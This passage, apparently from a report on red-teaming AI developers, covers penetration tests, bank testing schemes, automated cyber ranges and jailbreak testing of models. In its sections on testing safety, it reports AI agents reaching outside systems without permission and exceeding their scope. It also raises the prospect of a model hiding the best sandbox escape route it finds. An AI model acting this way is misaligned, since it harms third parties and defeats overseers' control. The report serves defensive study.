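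Finally, the testers retest the facility. If they repeat the same steps, they will only confirm that the developer has blocked one route. Suppose the developer removed the engineer's access to the storage system but left 40 colleagues with the same access. A good retest would try a colleague's account. Gekker and colleagues also want criteria for deciding when a finding calls for a change to the architecture, because a company can spend years patching individual routes without fixing the design flaw behind them.

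### When the defenders should know

In a purple-team exercise, attackers and defenders work together. The testers carry out one step, then everyone looks at what appeared on the defenders' screens. If nothing did, the defenders adjust their sensors and the testers repeat the step. Gekker and colleagues argue that this produces richer findings than separate attacking and defending teams, because the defenders can adapt immediately.

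The case for purple teaming is strongest at a facility whose defenders would miss most of a secret attack. After twelve weeks they would receive a long list of what they had missed and have to reconstruct each item from old records, if the records still existed. With the testers beside them, they could probably work through the same list in a week or two. Purple teaming also suits fragile equipment, because the engineers who operate it can watch each step and stop the test.

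A joint test is much less useful for finding out how people behave on an ordinary night, because defenders who know that an attack will start at ten o'clock will be watching the right screen. The analyst who dismissed the alert on day 8 would probably have taken it seriously in a joint session, and the developer would never have discovered its most important problem. An outsider who wants evidence about the facility's defences should therefore give more weight to the secret test, though the developer may well learn more per day from the joint one. The two work well together if the secret test comes first and the teams replay it afterwards.

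### Specifications for the strongest red teams

Companies can already buy red teaming that imitates OC3 and some OC4 attackers, though often at a high price. In their July 2026 agenda for the field, Gekker and colleagues report that no commercial service can fully simulate OC5. They also find no general standard for red teaming at this level, so developers have no reliable or externally verifiable way to evaluate their defences against the most capable states.

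The agenda ranks red-team specifications second by cost-effectiveness, but they are not among its ten most important items. More than 20 experts contributed to the agenda. Fourteen of them scored the priorities in a workshop, and seven others judged how hard each would be to carry out. The organisers then weighed each item's importance against the effort it required and the work already under way, and individual authors wrote the detailed proposals. Protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh for importance but outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness. The experts apparently regard red-team specifications as a fairly easy and neglected improvement, which is a more modest endorsement than second place suggests.

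The main worry is that a company can commission a weak exercise and advertise it as a thorough one. It might pay for too few people, forbid the tactics most likely to work, or leave the flaws they find unfixed. A specification should therefore state the team's size and depth of expertise, the length of the engagement, the budget, and the person-years of elite work. It should also state how much internal code the testers see at the start, how complex their malicious software may be, and when they may operate without the security team's knowledge. It should include deadlines for fixes and retests, so that the company accepts them before it knows what the testers will find.

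The agenda leaves the numbers open, and they will be the hardest part to agree on. Too little detail would let companies keep underfunding exercises, but Gekker and colleagues also expect some organisations to reject rules that are too rigid. If a specification for an OC4 test accepted 1.4 person-years plus generous starting access, companies could afford it, but somebody would have to judge whether the access made up for the missing 98.6 person-years.

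Red teams also face a conflict of interest, because the company being tested pays them and usually prefers a short list of findings. Gekker and colleagues suggest approving red-team firms in advance and rewarding them, in pay and reputation, for thorough work. They would also require different attack strategies from one exercise to the next, so that a firm could not simply repeat last year's attack and confirm that last year's repairs had held.

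OpenAI announced in *Security on the Path to AGI* (March 2025) that it had engaged the security firm SpecterOps to carry out realistic simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production environments. It described the assessments as continuous and intended to find vulnerabilities, improve detection and strengthen its response. The scope is encouragingly wide because it includes production, where customers' data and deployed models are. But the announcement doesn't give the attackers' goals, starting access or team size, or any findings, so a customer can't place the work on RAND's scale.

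The two companies also have other business together. In 2025, OpenAI planned to use the collaboration to produce training material on advanced security skills for its models. SpecterOps (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had chosen it for the first group of organisations with special access to its cyber-capable models. In June, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it would help bring OpenAI's capabilities to its own customers through a partner programme. SpecterOps therefore now has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the company it attacks, and an outsider relying on its verdict would want to know about them. None of this suggests that the testers hold back, and a firm that knows the client's systems well may find more vulnerabilities.

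### Government testers

Gekker and colleagues propose that governments lead or contribute to some tests of frontier AI companies. They argue that a government can provide a better assessment than a commercial firm because it can draw on concrete intelligence. An intelligence agency may know which suppliers a rival state has compromised or which kinds of employee it tries to recruit, while a commercial tester has to guess or rely on reports of operations already detected. Governments also employ many of the few people with experience working at OC5.

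Such tests also have serious drawbacks. An agency that finds an unknown flaw in widely used software may prefer to keep it for its own operations, leaving the developer without the repair it hoped for. The developer would also be showing a state how to reach its weights. It might accept this from its own government but have trouble explaining it to a customer abroad, such as a hospital. Gekker and colleagues want agreed rules for the scope of such tests, the handling of sensitive findings and the repairs. The rules on findings seem the most urgent, because a developer should know before it agrees to a test whether the agency must disclose everything it discovers.

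A mixed arrangement may be easier to accept. The government would describe the attacker and check that the scenario is realistic, and a private team approved by both sides would carry out the attack. Financial supervisors have run similar tests for more than a decade.

### How banks do it

In 2014 the Bank of England introduced CBEST, its scheme for testing banks and other important financial firms. The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common framework that national authorities can adopt. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required the financial firms that authorities select to undergo such tests. DORA calls them threat-led penetration tests, but their methods are closer to red teaming, because the testers pursue goals by attacking live systems and most of the defenders do not know that a test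 is under way.

| | CBEST | TIBER-EU | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | UK supervisors ask selected firms to take part | National authorities adopt the framework | EU law for selected firms |
| Who supplies the intelligence | An accredited outside firm | An outside firm | An outside firm |
| Who attacks | An accredited outside firm | Usually an outside firm | An outside firm, or in some cases the firm's own testers, with outsiders at least every third test |
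| How often | When supervisors ask | As national authorities decide | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval |

A specialist threat-intelligence firm first studies who would want to attack this particular bank and how such groups usually work, then writes scenarios for the testers to follow. The bank's own control group manages the exercise and can give the testers information or access if they get stuck. Officials from the supervising authority follow the exercise from planning to repair. Under DORA, the active attack lasts at least twelve weeks, and the testers and defenders then review it together in a purple-team exercise.

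The Bank of England publishes summaries of what CBEST tests find, without naming the firms. The tests mostly find mundane weaknesses, such as poorly protected passwords, excessive access rights, badly configured or outdated systems, gaps in monitoring, and staff whom testers can talk into helping them. The firms are large and have substantial security budgets, so the summaries are good evidence that realistic attacks find problems that routine controls have missed. The summaries are much weaker evidence that the tests prevent thefts, because they do not compare tested firms with similar untested ones.

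Under DORA, a technology provider can also hire an outside tester itself if a test could harm its other customers. The tester then runs a pooled test that covers several financial firms, one of which directs it. The operator of an AI data centre could likewise hire a tester for one thorough attack on the building and management systems its tenants share, instead of undergoing a separate attack for each developer.

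After a DORA test, the authority issues a document confirming that the firm followed the rules for the test, so that authorities in other EU countries can recognise the test. The document does not certify that the firm is secure, and the test has no pass mark. This is probably wise, because a firm graded pass or fail would have reason to choose easy scenarios and dispute the findings. Under DORA, a firm can admit a weakness and still receive the document if it has a plan to fix it.

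The banking model would need changes before it suited AI developers. A bank's likely attackers include criminal groups that commercial intelligence firms have tracked for years, but those firms know less about intelligence services, the attackers that matter most to a leading AI developer. Bank supervisors also had the power to demand cooperation when they designed these schemes. A three-year interval is long for a developer that may replace its models, and many of the machines they run on, several times between tests.

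### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral revealed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral was acting under Anthropic's bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report security flaws. Other developers run similar programmes, including OpenAI, which raised its highest reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025. A bounty gives many strangers general permission under published rules, but it lacks the private agreement, control group and shared log of a commissioned exercise. The dispute that followed Cathedral's disclosure was largely about questions that these would have settled.

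*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) describes how the agents got in through flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. This took them less than 12 hours, according to Cathedral's draft report, which the Washington Post reviewed. Anthropic says the researchers had already spent several days trying and failing to breach its own software, so the purchased software was apparently the easier way in.

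The agents found paths to meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and the company's internal Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed the researchers had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts of customers and partners and some basic user account records. It said they had not reached users' conversations with Claude, the source code or the model weights.

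A Chinese account of the Post's reporting, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), gives more of Anthropic's side. The company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day. It informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix. It had found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. However, the agents had already reached sensitive material by the time Anthropic detected the intrusion.

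Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty's rules by failing to disclose everything it had done, and of exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Both could be sincere, because the minimum depends on what a researcher is trying to prove. Opening one record is often enough to prove that a flaw exists, but proving that an intruder could reach salaries, job offers and internal messages requires much more access. In a commissioned exercise, the testers would have phoned the control group before going further, and a complete log would have settled any argument about what they had opened.

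The suppliers make it harder to settle who can authorize a test. Anthropic can invite people to attack its own accounts, but it has no obvious right to invite them to attack another company's product, which may hold many other customers' data. Excluding such products from its tests would leave out the route that worked. Large customers could write testing rights into their contracts, and DORA's pooled tests offer another model.

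Both sides have a stake in how serious the breach appears. Cathedral sells AI security tools and gains from a frightening result. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was previously the Pentagon's chief data officer and, as Yildirim notes, was reportedly involved in the department's public falling-out with Anthropic. Anthropic has customers to reassure. The most useful opinion comes from Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the report at the Post's invitation. According to 凤凰网, Stamos thought that the researchers had found significant problems, that many companies struggle with outside applications connected to their systems, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

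That seems a fair reading, but the case is also a reason for caution about judging a facility by whether attackers can reach a dummy file. The agents never reached the weights, so by that measure Anthropic's defences held. But the Slack messages included discussions of advanced AI models, which might help a rival build its own.

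## What makes testing continuous

The findings of a red-team exercise describe a facility as it was during the exercise. In the following weeks, the operator may install new racks, the developer may update its scheduling software, and a supplier may gain remote access. Any of these changes can open a new route to the model weights. Testing therefore needs to continue, but people use "continuous" to describe four different activities, one of which is not testing.

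### Four things called continuous

Some companies call testing continuous if it runs on a frequent schedule. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes one example, OSS Scanner, which periodically scans the code of any open-source project that signs up. An auditor can easily check that the tests ran on schedule by asking for their dates. But a flaw that appears the day after a test will stay in place at least until the next test.

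Others test whenever something changes, for instance when the operator installs new software on its management controllers. This directs effort to where new flaws are most likely, provided that somebody records the change. The release of a stronger AI model should also count as a reason to test again, because it may be able to break into an unchanged network that last year's models could not.

A third approach is to run automated attacks at all hours, increasingly with AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) commits the company to "investing in automation" so that its models can continuously test the boundaries of its research environment against simulated attacks. It gives no start date, frequency or target, so the commitment is hard for outsiders to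 check.

Monitoring looks for real attacks and is not a test. In the system that OpenAI introduced in the same announcement, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a fragment of text), and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. According to OpenAI, this takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Monitoring cannot reveal a flaw that nobody has tried to exploit. A year without alarms may mean that nobody attacked, or that the detectors missed every attack. A red team can tell which, because it knows when it attacked. If the hospital's vendor advertises continuous testing, the hospital should ask which of the four activities it is paying for.

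### From a finding to a permanent check

Whatever prompts a test, the operator first needs a current inventory of machines, accounts, software and outside connections. If it adds 200 servers but forgets to list 12 of them, an automated tester that works from the inventory will never attack those 12, however often it runs. The operator should therefore check the inventory against an independent source, such as delivery records.

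Suppose the testers then discover that the management controllers on the new servers still accept the manufacturer's default password. Someone triages the finding, deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and who must deal with it. This one is urgent because of the power a management controller gives an intruder. An engineer changes the passwords, and a tester tries the default password again on these servers and others.

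*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that after an incident in September exposed a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, the company paused training until it had confirmed the repair and done more red teaming. It had already hardened and red-teamed its research environments during a two-week pause that summer. Either the earlier testers missed the gap or a later change introduced it, and both are good reasons to repeat a test.

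After the retest, an engineer can turn the finding into a permanent check. A short program tries the default password on every controller each night and whenever new servers arrive. The next time a technician forgets to change one, the operator knows within a day. These checks preserve much of what the red teams have learned, even after the testers leave.

Such checks find only known flaws, and they can stop working without anyone noticing. If the operator moves the controllers to a different network, a badly written check may find nothing at the old addresses and report success every night. Engineers can guard against this by occasionally putting the flaw back on a spare machine to see whether the check catches it.

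### How long a flaw stays hidden

A simple calculation, which is only illustrative, shows why frequency matters so much. Suppose tests come every T days, and each test has a probability d of finding a given flaw, independently of the other tests. A flaw that appears at a random time waits T/2 days on average for the next test. The number of tests needed to find it averages 1/d, just as it takes six throws of a die on average to get a six. The first of those tests comes after T/2 days, and each of the remaining 1/d − 1 tests adds another T days. The average time to discovery is therefore

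T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2).

| Test | Days between tests (T) | Chance of finding the flaw (d) | Average days to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 365 | 0.6 | 426 |
| Yearly, never misses | 365 | 1 | 183 |
| Quarterly | 91 | 0.6 | 106 |
| Daily, automated | 1 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Daily, automated, weaker | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

On average, a daily test that misses a flaw 95 times out of 100 finds it sooner than a yearly test that never misses. Even a daily test that misses it 99 times out of 100 finds it sooner than a good team that tests every quarter.

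The flaw stays open after discovery until somebody repairs it. If repairs take 60 days, the flaw is open for about 80 days in total under the daily test with d = 0.05. Running that test ten times a day would shorten the total by about 18 days, but halving the repair time would shorten it by 30.

### Why repetition adds less than the formula suggests

Repeated tests are not independent. A program that tries the same techniques on the same system will tend to keep missing the same flaws. Suppose half the flaws in a system are of a kind that an automated tester has a 10 per cent chance of finding each day, and the other half are of a kind it can't find. It finds the first half in 9.5 days on average and never finds the rest. But because it finds about 5 per cent of all the flaws on its first day, an engineer might take d to be 0.05 and expect to wait about 20 days for a typical flaw. After a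 few months the tester's reports are empty, and the company may conclude that its system is secure.

Flaws with d = 0 for an automated tester include a technician who takes bribes, a door that doesn't latch, and a server missing from the inventory. If a yearly human team has a 0.6 chance of finding each of them, they last 426 days on average, and the average over both halves is about 218 days. Running the automated test twice as often would cut that figure by only two or three days, while sending the human team every six months would cut it by more than 100.

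Adding a second AI tester may not help much. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Two models from different developers may therefore also miss many of the same bugs. Changing the tools, the starting access and the goal from one test to the next should make the results more varied. An attacker with a similar model will probably find whatever the automated tester found, so defenders have reason to fix those flaws first.

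### What AI agents can already do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can hack by having them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest range so far.

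The Zero Energy range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. SpecterOps, which also attacks OpenAI's own systems under contract, helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for the models to find.

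The models began on a machine connected to the network but had no login to the company's systems. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the research department's computers. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

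At $168 a run, a company could attack a network like this every day for about $61,000 a year. The price also casts doubt on RAND's scale of attackers, which gives an amateur (OC1) a budget of $1,000, now enough for five median runs. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so an amateur cannot simply buy the same service from OpenAI. But anyone who obtained such a model without its safeguards could do much more than RAND's dollar figures suggest.

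*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the ways the test was easier than a real attack. Protective software ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. On the other hand, it had none of the old, half-forgotten systems that are on most companies' networks and would probably help an intruder. AISI also thinks better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the models' results.

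The runs are therefore strong evidence about this network but weaker evidence about a data centre with alert defenders. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a British government post from June, had already cautioned that synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real conditions. The lack of defenders matters much less for authorised testing, though, because a tester with permission doesn't need to hide, and a developer that wants a list of routes to its weights can test its alarms separately.

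The security firm Irregular found clearer limits when it tested one of the same models on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 per cent of easy challenges, 30 per cent of medium ones and 39 per cent of hard ones, up from between 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that human ideas of difficulty are a poor guide to what a model will miss. A developer worried about OC5 attackers should assume that automated testers still cannot find some of the flaws those attackers would use.

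AI developers have a further problem when they use their models to test the software that isolates those same models. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic has pre-release models look for ways out of its isolation software so that the company can close them. A model that pursued its own aims would have a reason not to report the best route it found. If a model reports no way out, that is therefore weak evidence that the software is secure, and the developer should repeat the test with a different model or with people.

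Automated attacks are best suited to large systems that change often, where most flaws are familiar and finding them quickly matters a great deal. Testing after each change makes the most sense where a single mistake could expose the model weights, such as at the gateway or in the storage system. Human testers are still needed to try deception and physical entry and to find unfamiliar combinations of small flaws. A company gets more from their visits if it turns each finding into a nightly check. Monitoring is needed to detect attacks that succeed despite the testing.

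### More findings than repairs

The best public evidence on repairs comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its Mythos model. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects, and the security firm VulnCheck examined the figures for 2 November. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that, by VulnCheck's count, maintainers had fixed 217 flaws and Anthropic had reported 4,866 more, which put the fixed share at about 4 per cent.

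VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also reports that Anthropic's total findings, including those it had not yet made public, grew by 11,813 in the 55 days after 8 September, or about 215 a day. Over the same period, the number marked as fixed grew by 15, or about one every four days.

The ledger probably undercounts repairs. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, so the ledger may be out of date. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave a higher count of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 reported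 flaws, which is still only about one in eight.

Triage also takes people. By October Anthropic's models had produced more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. By November the ledger showed that 94.2 per cent of the reviewed findings were real. OSS Scanner sends its findings to maintainers without that review. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports, rated six as minor and had nine left to assess. One project is a small sample, and its maintainers may define a vulnerability more strictly than Anthropic's reviewers do, but the curl results suggest that skipping the review mostly passes the work on to maintainers.

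An AI developer that tests its own cluster is in a better position, because it can order its own engineers to make the repairs. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Such repairs take staff away from other work. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy during an earlier push. If a company buys an automated tester but does not set aside engineers for repairs, most of the weaknesses it finds will remain unfixed.

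The time for repairs is also getting shorter. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will disclose serious flaws 30 days after it reports them, instead of 90, and other flaws after 45. It argues that a flaw no longer stays private for months now that other models can find it too. In the illustrative model, an attacker who searches every day with d = 0.05 finds the flaw after about 20 days, as does the defender. If the defender then takes 60 days to repair it, the attacker has plenty of time to exploit it. Anthropic will allow longer for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. Software built into accelerators and management controllers may well need more time too.

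### Inspectors who stay on site

People can provide continuity too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. They work at the plant full time, where they walk through it, read the logs and watch the staff test safety equipment. They answer to the commission, not the plant's owner. The commission limits how long they stay at one plant so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

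A resident inspector at an AI data centre would notice things that no automated tester looks for, such as staff propping open the loading-bay door on hot days, engineers marking a repair as finished when they have only planned it, or managers postponing the red-team exercise for the third time. The inspector could also choose the dates of surprise tests and check in person that repairs had been made.

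The comparison with nuclear power has limits. A reactor changes slowly, so an inspector can get to know it over several years. Much of what changes in an AI cluster is software, which nobody can inspect by walking around the building. The inspector would need wide access to records and configurations, which would make them a recruitment target for foreign intelligence services. People with the right knowledge are also scarce, and AI companies can pay them more than a regulator can. Most importantly, managers at a nuclear plant have to take a resident inspector seriously because the commission can order the plant to shut down. An inspector who was there only at a developer's invitation could write a critical report, but the developer could end the invitation.

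### Keeping the tests safe

In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems without permission. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs to find its cases. At that scale, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs will happen about 14 times. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that cyber tests are especially prone to such behaviour because they reward models for persistence and working around obstacles.

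Anthropic now requires a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, for cyber evaluations by default. The sandbox has no internet access. Its only outside connection is to the model being tested, and the keys to that connection stay outside the sandbox. OpenAI has set up its higher-risk research systems so that a single break-in should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

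Security experts interviewed for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) would go further and require a true air gap. This would be safer, but the model would also have to run inside the isolated site. Developers are understandably reluctant to give their weights to an outside tester, so air-gapped tests would probably have to take place on the developer's own premises, where the tester has less independence.

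Isolation is harder still when the target is a working data centre, because an agent in a sealed copy can't find mistakes that exist only in the original. Telling the agent to stay within the agreed scope is not enough. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that independent tests of that model found scope violations and gaps in monitoring. The operator should therefore enforce the limits in the network itself, by blocking outbound traffic and giving the agent accounts that work only on the agreed systems. The operator can still restrict the riskiest techniques to the copy.

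Somebody must also have the authority to stop a test. Under OpenAI's rules, the monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause it unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The two steps can take an hour, almost a fifth of the time GPT-6.2 Astra needed for its fastest complete break-in on AISI's range. Anthropic's new system blocks an attempted escape immediately and alerts the people in charge. Automatic blocking seems the better rule for agents that work this fast, even if it sometimes interrupts a harmless run.

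If an agent reaches somebody else's system, the owner needs to know quickly, because only the owner can check what the agent changed and block the route it used. The organiser should agree before the test who will notify the owner. Outside investigators can help establish what happened. For example, OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess its models' behaviour and to publish their findings along with the terms of their engagement.

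Responsibility can easily become unclear when a contractor runs the test. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Enhances Claude Security After Unauthorized Access Incidents* (2026) attributes the internet access in Anthropic's case to a misconfiguration with an outside testing partner. Anthropic now applies its isolation rules in full to partners that run cyber evaluations with their own tools. A shared standard still does not determine who checks the sandbox before each run. The contractor knows how it built the sandbox, but the developer knows more about what an unreleased model can do, so neither can judge the risk alone. A sensible contract would require the developer to state the model's known abilities and approve the isolation, and the contractor to try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before letting the model in.

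## Red teaming models in use

Anyone who can send text to a model can attack it. The hospital's staff can reach the developer's model through the gateway, and so can a criminal who pays for access. Attacks are often written in ordinary language. In a jailbreak, a user phrases a request so that the model gives help its rules forbid. A prompt injection can be a few sentences in a patient's letter. Neither requires a stolen password or much technical training, so far more people can try them than could break into the cluster.

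Results also vary from run to run, because a language model normally picks each word partly at random. It may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a request produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, which they found to be below 1 per cent but above zero for many requests. A jailbreak may therefore fail when a tester tries to show it to an engineer, whereas a default password would work again.

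Repairs to models are less certain too. Once the engineer changes the password, the old one is useless. Training a model to refuse one jailbreak also changes how it responds to similar wordings, but nobody can list the wordings that still work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which people attacked 13 models. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine of the models. The weakness therefore probably lies in how such models learn to follow instructions, so blocking the attacks' shared template would not remove it.

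Dziemian and colleagues recommend protecting the system around the model as well as the model itself, for example by limiting what the model can do. If the hospital's summariser has no means of sending email, a letter that fools it cannot make it email other patients' records to a stranger.

### Who attacks the model, and when

The developer's own staff can start testing before release and can see everything, including the filters around the model. They also keep old attacks, and for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods before carrying out new rounds with its latest automated attackers. OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement against these attacks, but a company that collects jailbreaks to fix them will tend to do better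 on its own collection than on attacks it has yet to see.

An update to an existing model can also prompt new tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update to two models and has separate sections on jailbreaks, jailbreaks spread over several messages, and prompt injection.

Contracted experts bring knowledge that the developer's staff may lack. A chemist, for instance, can tell whether a model's answer would work in a laboratory. But the developer chooses and pays them, so they have the same conflict of interest as the firms that red-team data centres. Government institutes don't depend on the developer's fees, but they can often test a model only if the developer gives them access.

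Public competitions and bounties bring in outsiders, who may try attacks that specialists would not think of. A competition lasts a few weeks and has fixed scenarios, while a bounty can stay open for years. If organisers pay for every success, participants tend to submit many small variations of one attack, whereas paying only for the first success against each target encourages them to look for new attacks. Bounty results are a poor basis for estimating how often attacks succeed, because participants report their successes and keep no record of failed attempts. Organisers who run a competition on their own website can log every attempt.

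Automated attackers are cheap enough to run after every change, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that human experts routinely succeeded where existing automated methods failed. Models have become much stronger since, so that gap has probably narrowed, but a developer would be unwise to assume it has closed.

### The UK institute's work with OpenAI

Most outside testing of models happens shortly before a launch, when the developer has little time to act on the findings. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) instead describes an ongoing collaboration with AISI that is not tied to an individual launch. AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

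AISI received prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse. It could also read the reasoning of the monitors, separate models that check conversations for forbidden content. OpenAI switched off some protections during testing so that AISI could attack the ones behind them, just as a red team can start inside a data centre's outer layers.

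The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning single approaches that work for a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers (the models that sort harmful content from harmless). Some flaws were configuration mistakes that let harmful content through without triggering moderation. Testing the model alone would have missed these mistakes, because they were in the product built around it.

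By the end of this period, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing one would trigger many moderation flags. A real attacker would therefore probably lose their account before finishing. Detecting attackers during development is a sensible aim because a model that never fails is not yet possible. It protects less against someone who gets a finished jailbreak from another person and needs only a few attempts. OpenAI also reported these results itself. Its report includes AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger, but gives no before-and-after success rates.

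AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It found two previously unknown software flaws that it at first thought were useless to an attacker. Its team then combined them with manipulation of the model to produce an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A team of only software testers or only jailbreakers might well have stopped before finding this attack.

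AISI has kept testing OpenAI's models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards, which worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. The models were therefore still vulnerable after a year of joint work, though cyber misuse requires different safeguards from biological misuse.

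AISI's results can also mislead a customer who doesn't check the test settings. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the full paper on the Zero Energy range, AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, and OpenAI (2026) noted in August that some outside cyber tests deliberately lower safeguards. Tests like these measure what a model could do. The hospital needs tests of how well the safeguards stop the model, run on the version it uses.

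This arrangement is voluntary. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. Customers can't count on continuous government testing when any developer can refuse it for its next model.

### Deciding what counts as a success

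It is clear whether a red team has managed to copy out a dummy file, but success against a model is often a matter of judgement. If a model explains in general terms how ransomware works when a user asks, some reviewers would call that a violation and others a decent answer to a student.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the company Scale AI tests models for such misuse. Scale sells this testing to AI developers, other companies and public bodies, so the post is partly an advertisement, but the method is sensible. Graders first score the request without reading the response, because the same request looks more malicious when the answer is dangerous than when it is harmless. They then score the response by what the user would still have to supply to cause harm. They grade the whole conversation, since three partial answers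 may add up to a working tool.

The two scores together give the severity, from P0 (critical) to P2 (medium). A working scanner written by the model is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, but a critical one if the user had named a target. A model with ten medium failures looks worse on a plain success rate than one with a single critical failure, though many customers would prefer the first.

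The choice of requests matters as much as the grading. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined 160 "harmful" requests from an earlier study, which had reported success rates above 80 per cent for political requests on two OpenAI models. They judged that only one of the ten political requests clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed, so the models may have been right to answer several of them.

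Most large tests also rely on a judge, usually another model, to decide which attacks succeeded. If the judge makes mistakes, the measured rate is on average

(share of real violations it catches × true rate) + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate)).

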